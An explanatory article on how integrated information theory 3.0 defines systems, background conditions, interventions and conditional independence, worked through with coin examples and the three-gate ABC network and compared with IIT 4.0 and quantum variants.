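# How integrated information theory 3.0 defines systems, cuts and cause-effect repertoires

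## What IIT 3.0 computes and the example used throughout

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004, and he and his colleagues have revised it several times since. According to the theory, a physical system is conscious to the extent that its causal structure is irreducible to that of its parts, meaning that its elements together constrain the system's past and future states in ways that they would not separately. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that, in this theory, consciousness is identical with this kind of causal structure and is as basic to the systems that have it as mass is to a particle.

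*An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) motivates the claim with two comparisons. The first is between a photodiode and a person, who can both tell light from dark. When a person sees light, that experience rules out an enormous number of others (every frame of every film, say), while the photodiode's state rules out only one alternative. So consciousness seems to need a lot of information. The second comparison is with a digital camera whose sensor consists of a million photodiodes. The sensor has 2^1,000,000 possible states, but nobody believes the camera is conscious. According to Tononi, the camera lacks integration because its photodiodes have no effect on one another. It would perform just as well if its sensor were cut into a million pieces.

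The mathematics of IIT has gone through four versions. Tononi's 2004 paper, now known as IIT 1.0, measured a system's general capacity to integrate information, regardless of its state. IIT 2.0, set out mainly in Balduzzi and Tononi's *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2008), made the measure depend on the current state of a network that updates in discrete steps. IIT 3.0, presented in Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi's *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), counts a system's effects as well as its causes and was the first version to set out explicit axioms and postulates. IIT 4.0, presented in Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues' *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022, published in a journal in 2023), uses a new measure of information and identifies the conscious system before working out its internal structure, whereas IIT 3.0 works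 out the structure first.

Version 4.0 is current, but it keeps much of 3.0. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) describes both versions as following the same core idea, calculating the difference between a full system and a partitioned one. Researchers also still use 3.0. *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network* (2026) applies it to a network of simple model neurons.

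### Axioms and postulates

IIT starts from experience and works towards physics, the reverse of the usual order in neuroscience. Its axioms are supposed to be undeniably true of every experience. Each axiom has a matching postulate, which states what a physical system must be like to have experiences. The 2014 version has five such pairs.

| Axiom, about experience | Postulate, about physical systems |
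|---|---|
| Existence: experience exists. | Mechanisms in a state exist. (A mechanism is anything with a causal role in the system, such as a neuron or a logic gate.) |
| Composition: an experience has many aspects in combination, such as a red triangle on the left and a blue square on the right. | Elementary mechanisms combine into higher-order ones. |
| Information: each experience is what it is by differing from other possible experiences. | A mechanism contributes only if its state constrains the system's possible causes and effects. |
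| Integration: an experience is irreducible to independent components. Seeing the word SONO is more than seeing SO on one half-page and NO on another. | The constraint must be irreducible to what independent parts would impose. |
| Exclusion: an experience has definite borders and a definite grain in space and time, and there is only one at a time. | Each mechanism has one cause and one effect, the most irreducible ones. Among overlapping systems only the most irreducible is conscious. |

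The last three postulates apply first to single mechanisms and then to systems of mechanisms. The theory therefore has two quantities, small phi (φ) for mechanisms and big phi (Φ) for systems.

How do the postulates follow from the axioms? Not by deduction. Oizumi and colleagues themselves describe the postulates as unproven assumptions about the physical world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows where the gap lies in the very first pair. To get from "experience exists" to "the system has causal power over itself", one needs the premise that whatever exists makes a difference to something. Epiphenomenalists, who hold that mental states have causes but no effects, reject that premise without any contradiction. Tononi's answer is that the step is an inference to the best explanation, and Albantakis and colleagues describe their own version of it in much the same terms. That is a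 respectable way to argue, but it means that someone can grant all five axioms and still turn down the postulates. (Whether the postulates in turn dictate the formulas is a separate dispute.)

In *Integrated information theory*, a broadly sympathetic review, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) single out exclusion as the one axiom that is not obvious from introspection, though they think it is a reasonable assumption. The 2004 version of the theory allowed an element to belong to several conscious systems at once. From 3.0 on, exclusion forbids this, so it determines which of many overlapping candidate systems has the experience.

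### The order of the calculation

IIT 3.0 starts with a network of elements in its current state and a subset of them, the candidate system, with everything outside it held fixed. Any subset of the candidate system's elements, in its current state, is a mechanism, and any subset whose past or future the mechanism might constrain is a purview. For each mechanism and purview, IIT computes two probability distributions: the cause repertoire, over the purview's previous states, and the effect repertoire, over its next states. It then splits the mechanism and purview into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and measures how far each repertoire shifts. The shift under the split that changes the repertoire least is φ. Each mechanism keeps the cause repertoire and the effect repertoire with the highest φ, and if both values are above zero, the mechanism and these two repertoires form a concept.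 The candidate system's concepts make up its conceptual structure. A cut replaces with noise all the connections that run in one direction between two parts of the system. IIT recomputes the concepts after each cut and measures how much the whole structure has changed. The change under the cut that alters the structure least is Φ. The calculation is repeated for every candidate system in the network, and a system with a higher Φ than any system overlapping it is a complex. According to IIT, the complex's conceptual structure is an experience, and its Φ is the amount of consciousness.

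### Three operations on probabilities

All these steps use the same three operations, which we can show with two fair coins. We toss the first coin. If it lands heads, we place the second coin heads up. If it lands tails, we toss the second coin too. With the first coin's result written first, HH has probability 1/2, HT has 0, and TH and TT have 1/4 each.

*Conditioning* means keeping only the outcomes that agree with a given fact and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the second coin shows heads. HH and TH remain, with probabilities 1/2 and 1/4. Dividing each by their total, 3/4, gives 2/3 and 1/3, so the first coin is heads with probability 2/3. Bayes' rule is the general formula for reasoning backwards in this way from a result to what preceded it.

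*Marginalising* means dropping a variable by adding up the probabilities over all its values. Adding the probabilities of HH and TH gives the second coin a 3/4 probability of heads regardless of the first coin, which leaves 1/4 for tails. The same method gives the first coin a probability of 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails.

*Taking a product* means multiplying separate distributions to get a joint distribution, as if the coins were independent. Here is the product of the two marginal distributions beside the actual joint distribution.

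| Outcome | Actual probability | Product of the marginals |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 1/2 | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 |
| HT | 0 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 |
| TH | 1/4 | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 |
| TT | 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 |

The columns differ by 1/8 in every row. They would agree if the coins were independent, so the difference is due to the link between the coins. Small phi measures roughly this kind of difference, with a repertoire replacing the first column and a product over the two parts replacing the second.

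The other two operations, conditioning and marginalising, are just as common. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the standard software for these calculations, uses conditioning to hold the elements outside the candidate system fixed, then marginalising to remove them from the result. *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (2020) builds the repertoires of IIT 3.0 in a similar way, by running the system forward one step, marginalising away everything except a single element of the purview, repeating this for each element, and multiplying the results.

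### Setting states instead of watching them

The coins also show why observed probabilities are not enough to identify causes. Seeing heads on the second coin raises the probability of heads on the first from 1/2 to 2/3. But if an experimenter turns the second coin heads up by hand, the probability for the first stays at 1/2, because the second coin doesn't affect the first. If the experimenter instead turns the first coin heads up, the second will always be heads. Observation shows that the two coins are correlated, but it takes intervention to show which one affects the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(x) for a state that an experimenter imposes, to distinguish it from a state that merely occurs. The probabilities in IIT are all of the do(x) kind.

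A second reason is that observed frequencies depend on the first coin's bias as well as on the rule connecting the coins. Suppose the first coin lands heads nine times in ten. Over many rounds, it will have landed heads in 18 out of 19 of those where the second coin shows heads (0.9 divided by 0.95). Setting the first coin by hand, to heads in half the trials and tails in the other half, isolates the rule. The first coin is then heads in 2/3 of the trials where the second shows heads, however biased the first coin is.

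To find the causes of a system's current state, IIT gives every possible earlier state equal weight, lets the system take one step, and applies Bayes' rule to the trials that end in the current state. Balduzzi and Tononi illustrate this with three AND gates, each of which turns on if the other two were both on. Of the eight possible earlier states, only 110 leads to 001, so the state 001 reduces eight possible causes to one, which is 3 bits of information. Four states lead to 000, so the state 000 only halves the possibilities, which is 1 bit.

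The approach dates from the first version of the theory, in which Tononi replaced one half of a system with independent noise sources to find all the effects that half could have on the other, including those that would not occur if the system were left to itself. Mayner and colleagues explain that IIT 3.0 uses interventions because it measures direct causal influence across a single time step, whereas the state frequencies of an undisturbed system also reflect the influence of states more than one step back. They define two interventions that are used at every stage. Fixing an element means holding it in the same state in every trial, and noising it means setting it to a state chosen uniformly at random.

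Albantakis and colleagues also draw a reason from the theory of consciousness itself. They use a uniform distribution over possible states rather than an observed one because they hold that what a system is for itself should not depend on what an observer happened to record. A critic could accept the case for intervening and still ask why the states must be weighted equally, since an experimenter can impose them in any proportion.

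IIT is hard to apply to a brain in practice because nobody can put a brain into each of its possible states and see what comes next. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, point out that IIT needs the causal structure of a system to be known in advance, and that the literature usually leaves this requirement unstated. The requirement is harmless for logic gates because each gate's rule determines what every intervention would produce, so we can write down the results without performing any interventions.

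### The network ABC

Oizumi and colleagues illustrate most of their definitions with one network of three gates. Each gate is either on (1) or off (0), takes input from the other two, and has no connection to itself. All three update at the same time.

| Element | Gate | Inputs | On at the next step if | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | OR | B and C | at least one input is on | 1 |
| B | AND | A and C | both inputs are on | 0 |
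| C | XOR | A and B | exactly one input is on | 0 |

The current state, written in the order ABC, is 100. The gates determine the next state. B and C are both off, so A turns off. C is off, so B stays off. Exactly one of A and B is on, so C turns on. The network therefore goes to 001. Repeating this for the other seven states would complete its transition table.

*IIT 3.0 Paper (2014)*, a page in PyPhi's documentation, recomputes the published figures for this network in sequence, up to a Φ of about 1.92. PyPhi's *examples*, a catalogue of ready-made networks, also includes a "basic" network that is easy to confuse with this one. It has the same OR and XOR gates, but its B copies C, so its results are different.

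Watching the ABC network run reveals little about how its gates work. Once in state 100, the network alternates forever between 100 and 001 if left alone, with A and C swapping values at every step and B staying off. An observer with a perfect record of this could reasonably conclude that A and C copy each other and that B can never turn on, and would be wrong about all three gates. The observer would also name 001 as the only possible predecessor of 100, but setting the network to each of its eight states in turn reveals a second one, 110. IIT gives the two predecessors equal weight, although the network will never enter 110 again unless something outside puts it there.

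## How a system is defined: elements, transition probabilities and background conditions

A system in IIT 3.0 consists of elements, S1 to Sn, and a map T. Each element has a finite set of possible states, and a state of the system specifies one state for each element. The set of all system states (the state space) is therefore the product of the elements' sets. Three elements with two states each, for example, have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint states. T takes each state of the system to a probability distribution over its states one step later. Johannes Kleiner and Sean Tull define a system this way in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*. They also require that, given the system's present state, the elements update independently of one another.

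T can also take a distribution over states as its input. If a system has probability 1/2 of being in each of two states, T returns an equal mixture of the results for those states. Noising an element therefore means giving it a uniform distribution and applying T as usual.

The transition probability matrix (TPM) is T written as a table. The gates of ABC are deterministic, so each row of its TPM contains a single 1 and seven 0s, and listing the next state for each current state is enough.

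| State now (ABC) | A next (B or C) | B next (A and C) | C next (exactly one of A, B) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 001 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 111 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |

Each row shows a state's effect, and a state's causes can be found by looking for it in the last column. The current state, 100, appears there twice, in the rows of its two predecessors, 110 and 001. The states 010 and 011 don't appear in that column, so the network can be in them only if something outside the network puts it there.

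Oizumi and colleagues print the full square matrix, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. It has 64 entries for three binary elements. Mayner and colleagues store only the probability that each element will be on next, given each present state, which takes 8 × 3 = 24 entries. For ten elements, the square matrix has about a million entries and the compact one has 10,240. The compact form loses no information as long as the elements update independently.

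All the information about the system used in the analysis comes from this table. PyPhi also accepts a list of connections, but uses it only to save time. Without the list, it assumes that every element may affect every other and still gets the right answer. Albantakis and colleagues state for version 4.0 that intrinsic physical properties and laws of nature have no further role beyond the transition probabilities. The calculation treats a circuit of transistors and a circuit of neurons as the same system if they have the same elements, states and table.

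That makes the choice of elements very important, but the definition takes them as given. Oizumi and colleagues assume that their logic gates are the units with the strongest causal interactions. Albantakis and colleagues would like to start from the smallest units anyone can observe and manipulate, but concede that no practical model will do so.

### Carving ABC out of a larger network

The 2014 paper introduces ABC as part of a six-element network, ABCDEF, in which D, E and F are in state 010. According to PyPhi's documentation, D's only connection is to A, E's only connection is from B, and F has no connections, so the OR gate A has three inputs, B, C and D. The paper's figure doesn't show gates for D, E and F, and PyPhi implements them as OR gates by assumption. E therefore copies B, while D and F, which have no inputs, always turn off.

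The whole network has 64 states. Getting an eight-row table for ABC out of its 64-row table takes two steps:

1. Condition on the outside elements. Keep only the eight rows in which DEF is 010.
2. Marginalise the outside elements out of the next state. The row for 110010, for example, leads to 100010. Dropping the last three digits leaves 110 → 100.

Kleiner and Tull write this as T_M = ⟨M⊥|T|s_M⊥⟩, where M is the candidate system and M⊥ is everything outside it. Read from right to left, the formula inserts the current state of the outside elements, applies T, and discards the outside elements from the result. With D off, A turns on exactly when B or C is on, and the formula gives the table above.

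If D were on, A would turn on at every step, whatever B and C did. Only two rows of the table would change: 000 would lead to 100, and 100 would lead to 101. The current state 100 would have three possible predecessors (000, 110 and 001) instead of two. More importantly, nothing inside ABC would affect A any longer. Replacing the signals from B and C to A with noise would make no difference, so the Φ of ABC would fall from 1.92 to zero. According to IIT, then, whether ABC is conscious can depend on the state of an element outside it.

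Grasso, Juel and colleagues (2024), in *Glossary of IIT Terms*, suggest that the background conditions of human consciousness probably include oxygenated blood, the level of subcortical activation and the state of sensory relay cells in the thalamus. Consciousness depends on a blood supply, but few people would conclude that blood is part of what has the experience.

The second step, marginalising, discards information that an observer might want. E copies B and is on now, so B must have been on one step ago. Only 110, of the two possible predecessors of 100, can therefore have occurred. IIT still gives 110 and 001 equal weight, because E is outside the candidate system and the question is how far the state of ABC constrains its own past. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether that is the right question.

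### Fixed outside, noised inside

Inside the candidate system, by contrast, IIT holds only the mechanism being assessed, such as B, in its current state and, as Oizumi and colleagues specify, treats the other elements as independent sources of noise. The same element may therefore be fixed in one calculation and random in another.

When B and D are off, how B constrains the next state of A depends on the candidate system. If the candidate system is ABC, C is inside it and IIT noises C, so A will be on with probability 1/2. If the candidate system is AB, C is outside it and IIT holds C at 0, so A copies B and will certainly be off. B is an AND gate that now has one input fixed at 0, so it can never turn on. A therefore has no effect on B, and Φ is zero.

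In the candidate system AC, B is held at 0, so A copies C and C copies A. The observer who took A and C for copies of each other was wrong about the gates, but would have described this candidate system correctly.

The uniform noise inside the system follows from the intrinsic perspective (what the system is for itself, as opposed to for an observer). In their preprint, Albantakis and colleagues use the same perspective to justify the other half of the rule, arguing that outside units should be fixed because they don't contribute directly to what the system is. Together, the two halves mean that only the system's own alternative states count as possibilities. This principle is coherent, but it means that redrawing the system's boundary changes the causal relation between two elements even though the wiring stays the same. IIT redraws the boundary constantly because finding a complex requires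 comparing all the candidate systems in a network.

### When to fix the background

The fixing rule is straightforward for effects, because the candidate system's next state depends on the current state of the outside elements, which is the state IIT holds fixed. But the system's current state depends on the state of the outside elements at the previous moment, so the rule is not straightforward for causes.

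According to the glossary of the 2014 paper, both the past and the current states of the outside elements are fixed at their actual values. In the paper's example, DEF is 010 at both times, so only one table is needed. Later formalisations dropped the distinction between past and current states. PyPhi, as Mayner and colleagues describe it, conditions on the outside elements at time *t* and derives a single table for both causes and effects. Kleiner and Tull do the same, and *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) summarises IIT 3.0 as conditioning on the current state of the outside elements throughout.

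Holding outside elements at their current state makes no difference if the candidate system is the whole network, or if the outside elements that feed into it have not changed since the last step. Otherwise it can matter a great deal. For example, if the network consists of only the three gates and is in state 110, its previous state must have been 111. If the candidate system is AB, C is outside it and is held at its current value, 0. B can never turn on while C is off, but B is on. The method therefore classes AB's current state as impossible, even though the network has just entered it, because it holds C at 0 when C was 1 at the previous step.

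PyPhi's developers noticed such cases and wrote in their release notes, which Safety CLI reproduces, that a state may be impossible for the whole network but possible for a subsystem, or the other way round. For example, the network cannot reach a state with D on, because D never turns on by itself, but ABC can still be in state 100 while D is on. PyPhi checks the candidate system's state and does not analyse the system if that state is unreachable. According to the documentation of *compute.network*, the search for complexes skips such systems. Kleiner and Tull instead keep them and assign the impossible cause repertoire an intensity of zero, so that it contributes nothing. Either way, the candidate system drops out for what looks like a bad reason.

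Version 4.0 eventually changed the rule, though not at first. The preprint of December 2022 still fixed the outside units in their current state for causes and effects alike, and so did Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, which appeared that February. The version that Albantakis and colleagues published in October 2023 has two tables, one for effects and one for causes. The effect table is the old one. The cause table takes three steps:

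1. Start with every previous state of the whole network equally likely and apply Bayes' rule to the network's current state. This gives a probability for each previous state of the outside elements. In a deterministic network it amounts to counting predecessors.
2. For each element of the candidate system separately, average its transition probabilities over those outside states.
3. Multiply the results for the separate elements.

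In the example of AB, the only predecessor of 110 is 111, so C was on with probability 1 and the impossibility disappears. The candidate system AC is less clear-cut when the network is in state 100. The possible predecessors are 110 and 001, so B was on or off with probability 1/2 each. The rules then give different results for the previous state of AC, given that AC is now 10.

| How B's previous state is set | AC was 00 | AC was 10 | AC was 01 | AC was 11 |
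|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual past state, if the network came from 110 (B on) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Actual past state, if it came from 001 (B off) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Current state, as in PyPhi's treatment of 3.0 (B off) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inferred from the current state, as in published 4.0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the network was previously in state 110, then AC was in state 10, but the third row gives that state zero probability. In that case, the rule behind the row is wrong about the causes, because it excludes the state that occurred.

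The first two rows show the difficulty with using the actual past, as the 2014 glossary prescribes. The network is in state 100 in both, yet the causes of AC differ with a history that cannot be recovered from the current state of the three gates. If an experience is identical to the causal structure of a system in its current state, that structure can hardly depend on such a history. The inference in version 4.0 uses only information available in the present state. Grasso and colleagues give much the same reason for it, noting that the current state of the background units is informative about their previous state.

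The new rule can give a positive probability to a past state of the candidate system that was impossible in the network as a whole. Here, AC = 00 gets a probability of 1/6, although it could not have led to AC = 10 under either state of B. If B had been off, A would now be off, and if B had been on, C would now be on. The probability is positive because the second step averages over B separately for A and for C, as if each had its own B. Albantakis and colleagues do this on purpose, to remove any correlation between the elements due to a shared background.

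The revision can make little difference in practice. Both versions of the 4.0 paper open with a three-unit example, *aBC*, and report 4.0's measure of system integration for parts of it. The value for unit *a* alone fell from 0.06 in the preprint to 0.04 in the published paper, probably because of the new cause table. The value for the pair *aB* stayed at 0.17, and the pair remained the complex.

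Other work does use the actual past. PyPhi has a separate module for actual causation, which identifies what caused what in an observed transition. The module takes the network's states before and after the transition, and can noise the background instead of freezing it. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which connects IIT with the free energy principle (a theory in which organisms persist by minimising surprise), also fixes background elements in their past state when it computes causes.

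### The abstract definition of a system

Kleiner and Tull also ask how much of all this the IIT algorithm really needs. Their answer is the notion of a *system class*, a collection of systems in which each system S comes with four things:

1. a set of states;
2. for each state, a set of subsystems, each with a state that it inherits from S;
3. a set of decompositions, including a trivial one that leaves S whole;
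4. for each decomposition, a cut system and a corresponding cut state.

Subsystems and cut systems must also belong to the class, which includes an empty system. Changing a system's state or cutting the system must not change the number of subsystems.

This list does not include elements, gates, time steps or probabilities. They belong to the specific class of systems that IIT 3.0 uses, and they enter the general algorithm only through the cause and effect repertoires, which Kleiner and Tull specify separately. The algorithm does require closure, meaning that a part of a system, or a system with some connections cut, must also be a system, so that one can apply the same analysis to it.

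The second item also covers background conditions, the fixed states of the elements outside a subsystem. Subsystems belong to a system *in a state* because these conditions help determine how a subsystem evolves. ABC with D off and ABC with D on have the same elements and the same eight states, but different maps T, so in this framework they are different systems. The two tables of version 4.0 would not fit Kleiner and Tull's concrete definition, which gives each subsystem a single map, but they could fit the abstract one, which does not mention T.

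Kleiner and Tull's second example is a quantum version of IIT that Zanardi, Tomka and Venuti proposed in 2018. It has infinitely many states, which are density matrices (the quantum counterpart of probability distributions). Its cuts replace part of the input with a maximally mixed state, where IIT 3.0 uses uniform noise. A subsystem's evolution is still defined in the same way as ABC's. The subsystem is combined with the current state of everything outside it, the whole evolves for one step, and the outside part is discarded.

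## Conditional independence: why elements must update separately

IIT 3.0 accepts a system only if its elements' next states are independent of one another, given the current state of the whole system. If s is the current state and s′ = (s′1, ..., s′n) is a possible next state, the condition is

Pr(s′ | s) = Pr(s′1 | s) × Pr(s′2 | s) × ... × Pr(s′n | s)

for every s and every s′.

The condition allows elements to be correlated overall. Suppose the eight current states of ABC are equally likely. At the next step, A will be on in six of the eight cases and B in two, and A will be on in both of those two. The probability that both are on is therefore 1/4. If they were independent, it would be 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. The correlation arises because C feeds both gates. But once we know the current state, say 100, learning A's next state doesn't change the probability that B will be on.

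Every deterministic system meets the condition. For example, ABC always goes from 100 to 001, so A is off with probability 1, B is off with probability 1 and C is on with probability 1. The product for 001 is therefore 1. Any other next state differs from 001 in at least one element, so its product is 0.

Random systems can also meet this condition, as long as each element has its own source of randomness. If each gate in ABC independently gave the wrong output one time in ten, the network would go from 100 to 001 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, as the condition requires. If a power dip made all three gates fail together one time in ten, the probability of 001 would be 0.9. The condition would then fail, because each gate would still be right nine times in ten and the product of their individual probabilities would still be 0.729.

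### A hidden coin

The simplest system that violates conditional independence has two elements, X and Y. At each step someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and both elements turn on for heads and off for tails, whatever their current state.

| Next state (XY) | Actual probability | Product of the marginals |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

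Conditional independence is restored if the coin becomes an element, Z, whose current state is the toss that X and Y will show at the next step. At that step, Z takes the result of a new toss. If Z is on now, XYZ goes to 110 or 111 with probability 1/2 each. X and Y are each on with probability 1 and Z with probability 1/2, so multiplying the elements' separate probabilities gives the joint probabilities.

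The condition also holds if the candidate system is XY and Z is outside it. IIT fixes Z in its current state, which makes the next states of X and Y certain. More generally, fixing the background cannot violate the condition, because it only selects rows from a table that already satisfies it.

### The reason for the condition

Mayner and colleagues derive the condition from the assumption that elements influence one another only from one time step to the next, never instantaneously. *Causal Composition* builds the same assumption into the network's graph, where all of an element's parents (the elements that directly influence it) are in the previous time slice. The independence must hold both when an experimenter sets the parents' states and when an observer only records them.

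In *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements*, Gomez, Mayner and colleagues (2020) call conditional independence equivalent to the absence of causation within a time step, given a sufficiently detailed causal model. The condition therefore rests on two premises, that nothing acts within a time step and that the description leaves out no common cause. If it leaves out a common cause of two elements, the condition can fail even though neither element affects the other within a step. IIT 4.0, as Albantakis and colleagues present it, keeps the condition and assumes a complete description of the system.

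How to handle a correlation that remains is less clear. PyPhi rejects a full square table that breaks the condition. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023), in *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism*, write that IIT ignores such correlations in classical systems because they are not intrinsic to the system. The published version, *Computing the Integrated Information of a Quantum Mechanism*, attributes them to incomplete knowledge. The system XY therefore cannot be analysed under PyPhi's rule, but it counts as two independent coins if the correlation is ignored.

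The second policy has some merit, since X and Y do nothing to produce their agreement. But users of PyPhi can adopt it without noticing. Any table in the software's compact format satisfies the condition, because the format doesn't record joint probabilities. If someone enters 1/2 for X and 1/2 for Y in every row, PyPhi treats X and Y as independent and gives no error message.

### Tables, cuts and distances

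The most obvious benefit of conditional independence is the compact format, which describes ABC with 24 numbers instead of 64. Each of the three columns is the rule for one gate. Because each gate has only two inputs, four rows are enough for each rule, which reduces the total to 12 numbers.

Separate rules also make it possible to cut a single connection. To cut the connection from B to A, PyPhi averages A's table over the two states of B and leaves the other tables unchanged. When C is off, A would normally take B's state, so after the cut it is on with probability 1/2. When C is on, A is on regardless of B. From 100, the network with this cut goes to 001 or 101 with probability 1/2 each.

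Averaging the full table over B would replace C's input from B with noise, as well as A's. The rows for 100 and 110 lead to 001 and 100 respectively, so the result would be an equal mixture of those two states. To cut only the connection from B to A, we change A's rule and then multiply the separate rules to get the new joint table. This works only if the full table factors into separate rules. The cuts that define Φ change the elements' rules in the same way, for all the connections in one direction.

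The third benefit is speed. IIT 3.0 compares repertoires by the earth mover's distance (EMD), the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the probability moved times the number of elements that must change state. After the cut from B to A, half of the probability has moved from 001 to 101, a change in one element, so the distance is 1/2. Mayner and colleagues use a theorem to get the same answer faster. If both distributions are products of single-element distributions, the EMD is the sum of the distances for the separate elements. For a binary element, that distance is the change in its probability of being on, which here is 1/2 for A and zero for B and C. The general algorithm takes time proportional to n × 2^(3n) for n elements, while the shortcut takes time proportional to n. For ten elements, that is roughly ten billion steps versus ten, ignoring constant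 factors.

The shortcut works for effect repertoires but not for cause repertoires, because the condition holds only forwards in time. A is on now, so BC must have been in 10, 01 or 11 one step ago, with probability 1/3 each. B and C were therefore each on with probability 2/3, and multiplying the marginals would give the state 00 a probability of 1/9, even though 00 could not have turned A on. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham point out that this asymmetry makes causes and effects formally different in IIT even when the system's dynamics are reversible.

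### Elements with more than two states

Conditional independence does not require elements to be binary. Gomez and colleagues extended PyPhi to elements with any finite number of states. If a system has S states and its n elements have M states each, the compact table becomes an array of S × n × M probabilities. If the elements have different numbers of states, the array no longer has a regular shape, so the extended software stores the full S × S table instead. The software also replaces the EMD with a newer distance measure.

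Converting elements with more than two states into binary ones can add states whose transitions the original model doesn't define. Gomez and colleagues tried this conversion on a model of the tumour-suppressor protein p53 and its regulator Mdm2. One element has three states and two have two, which makes 12 states. The standard conversion replaces the three-state element with two binary ones, so the new system has 16 states, four of which correspond to nothing in the original. IIT requires a transition table with a row for every state. Since each of the four missing rows could lead to any of the 16 states, there are 16^4 = 65,536 deterministic ways to complete the table.

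Two other conversion methods supply the missing rows. With one, only single elements have irreducible causes and effects, as in the original model. The other adds connections, which produce many irreducible combinations of elements and a higher Φ. Neither reproduces the original Φ. In random networks, even the more faithful method sometimes changed Φ from zero to a positive value, or from positive to zero.

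Gomez and colleagues conjecture that a binary version always exists if its transitions may be random. When a three-state element enters its middle state, the two binary elements representing it would go to 10 or 01 with equal probability. As described, though, that transition violates conditional independence. Each binary element would be on with probability 1/2, so if the two updated independently, they would end up in 00 or 11 half the time.

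Merging elements has the opposite effect. If X and Y count as one element with four states, the hidden coin no longer violates conditional independence, because there is no second element. But a single element also has no parts for a cut to separate. More generally, merging reduces the number of mechanisms, and therefore the structure that IIT can find. A table with 16 states could describe four binary elements, which form 15 possible mechanisms, or two four-state elements, which form three. Gomez and colleagues found that the Φ values of such pairs of systems are correlated but typically different. Whether a system meets the condition and how integrated it is therefore both depend on how its elements are chosen, which the table of states does not determine.

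### Coarse time steps and recorded data

Adding the coin as an element doesn't help if the time step is too long. If an observer looks at XYZ only every second step, X and Y will show the toss that Z makes in between, which is not part of the current state. They will be 00 or 11 with probability 1/2 each, so conditional independence fails again. A deterministic network doesn't have this problem, because two deterministic steps together are still deterministic.

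IIT allows larger elements and longer time steps. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016) groups several small elements, operating over several small time steps, into one larger element. It treats any remaining direct interactions between the small elements as not intrinsic to the larger system, so they contribute nothing to its causal power. As before, discounting interactions keeps the calculation consistent, but the longer the time step, the more real interactions it may discard.

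The condition is most at risk in recordings of brain activity. Mayner and colleagues warn that a transition table estimated from an observed time series, such as an EEG, may not satisfy it, and they advise users to check. Electrodes miss most of the neurons that drive the activity they record, and a single source can reach several electrodes at once, just as the coin reaches both X and Y. Even if the real system meets the condition exactly, sampling error means that frequencies estimated from a finite recording will hardly ever factor exactly, so a useful check needs some tolerance.

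Other measures of integrated information, designed to be practical for data, do not assume conditional independence, and they treat simultaneous correlations differently. *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* compares two of them. Stochastic interaction adds up the uncertainty of each part's next state given that part's current state, then subtracts the uncertainty of the whole system's next state given its current state. For X and Y this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, so two elements that never affect each other count as integrated. Geometric integrated information removes only the influences of one part's past on another part's present and keeps simultaneous correlations. Its value for X and Y is zero, so it is the better guide to causal integration when hidden common causes are likely.

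### Copying the current state

*Integrated Information in Process Theories* (Tull and Kleiner, 2020) expresses the condition as a diagram. Wires stand for systems and boxes for processes, which can run one after another or side by side (formally, a symmetric monoidal category). The evolution T is a box with one output wire for each element. Discarding all the output wires except one leaves that element's own process. The condition holds if T is equivalent to copying the current state once for each element, feeding one copy to each element's own process, and putting the outputs side by side.

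The original box for X and Y contains one coin, and its result goes to both output wires. The separate processes for X and Y each contain their own coin, so running them side by side involves two tosses, which disagree half the time.

The copying applies to definite states. If the current state is uncertain, the copies still agree with one another, so any correlation the elements already had can persist. *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, by the same two researchers, requires the product formula to hold for every probability distribution over current states, which is too strong. For example, two elements that never change are deterministic and should qualify. But if they are equally likely to be in 00 and 11 now, the same will be true at the next step, whereas the product of the marginals will again give 1/4 to each of the four states.

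Directional cuts also require copying, although cuts in both directions do not. When IIT cuts the connections from one part of a system to another, elements in the second part receive noise while elements in the first still receive the true state, so the state has to go to more than one place.

### Entangled systems

Quantum theory has no general copying operation, a result called the no-cloning theorem. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a binary element, can be in state |0⟩, in state |1⟩, or in a superposition such as |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. A CNOT gate flips a second qubit if the first is |1⟩. If the second qubit starts in |0⟩, the gate copies |0⟩ and |1⟩, turning them into |00⟩ and |11⟩. But quantum processes are linear, so the gate turns |+⟩ into (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, not into two copies of |+⟩, which would be |++⟩. Any device that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ fails on |+⟩ for the same reason. An operation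 can copy just those two states, but that pair has no special status in quantum theory, so Tull and Kleiner's diagram has no canonical quantum version. They suggest that a more general notion than copying, called a leak, might help to combine quantum IIT with IIT 3.0.

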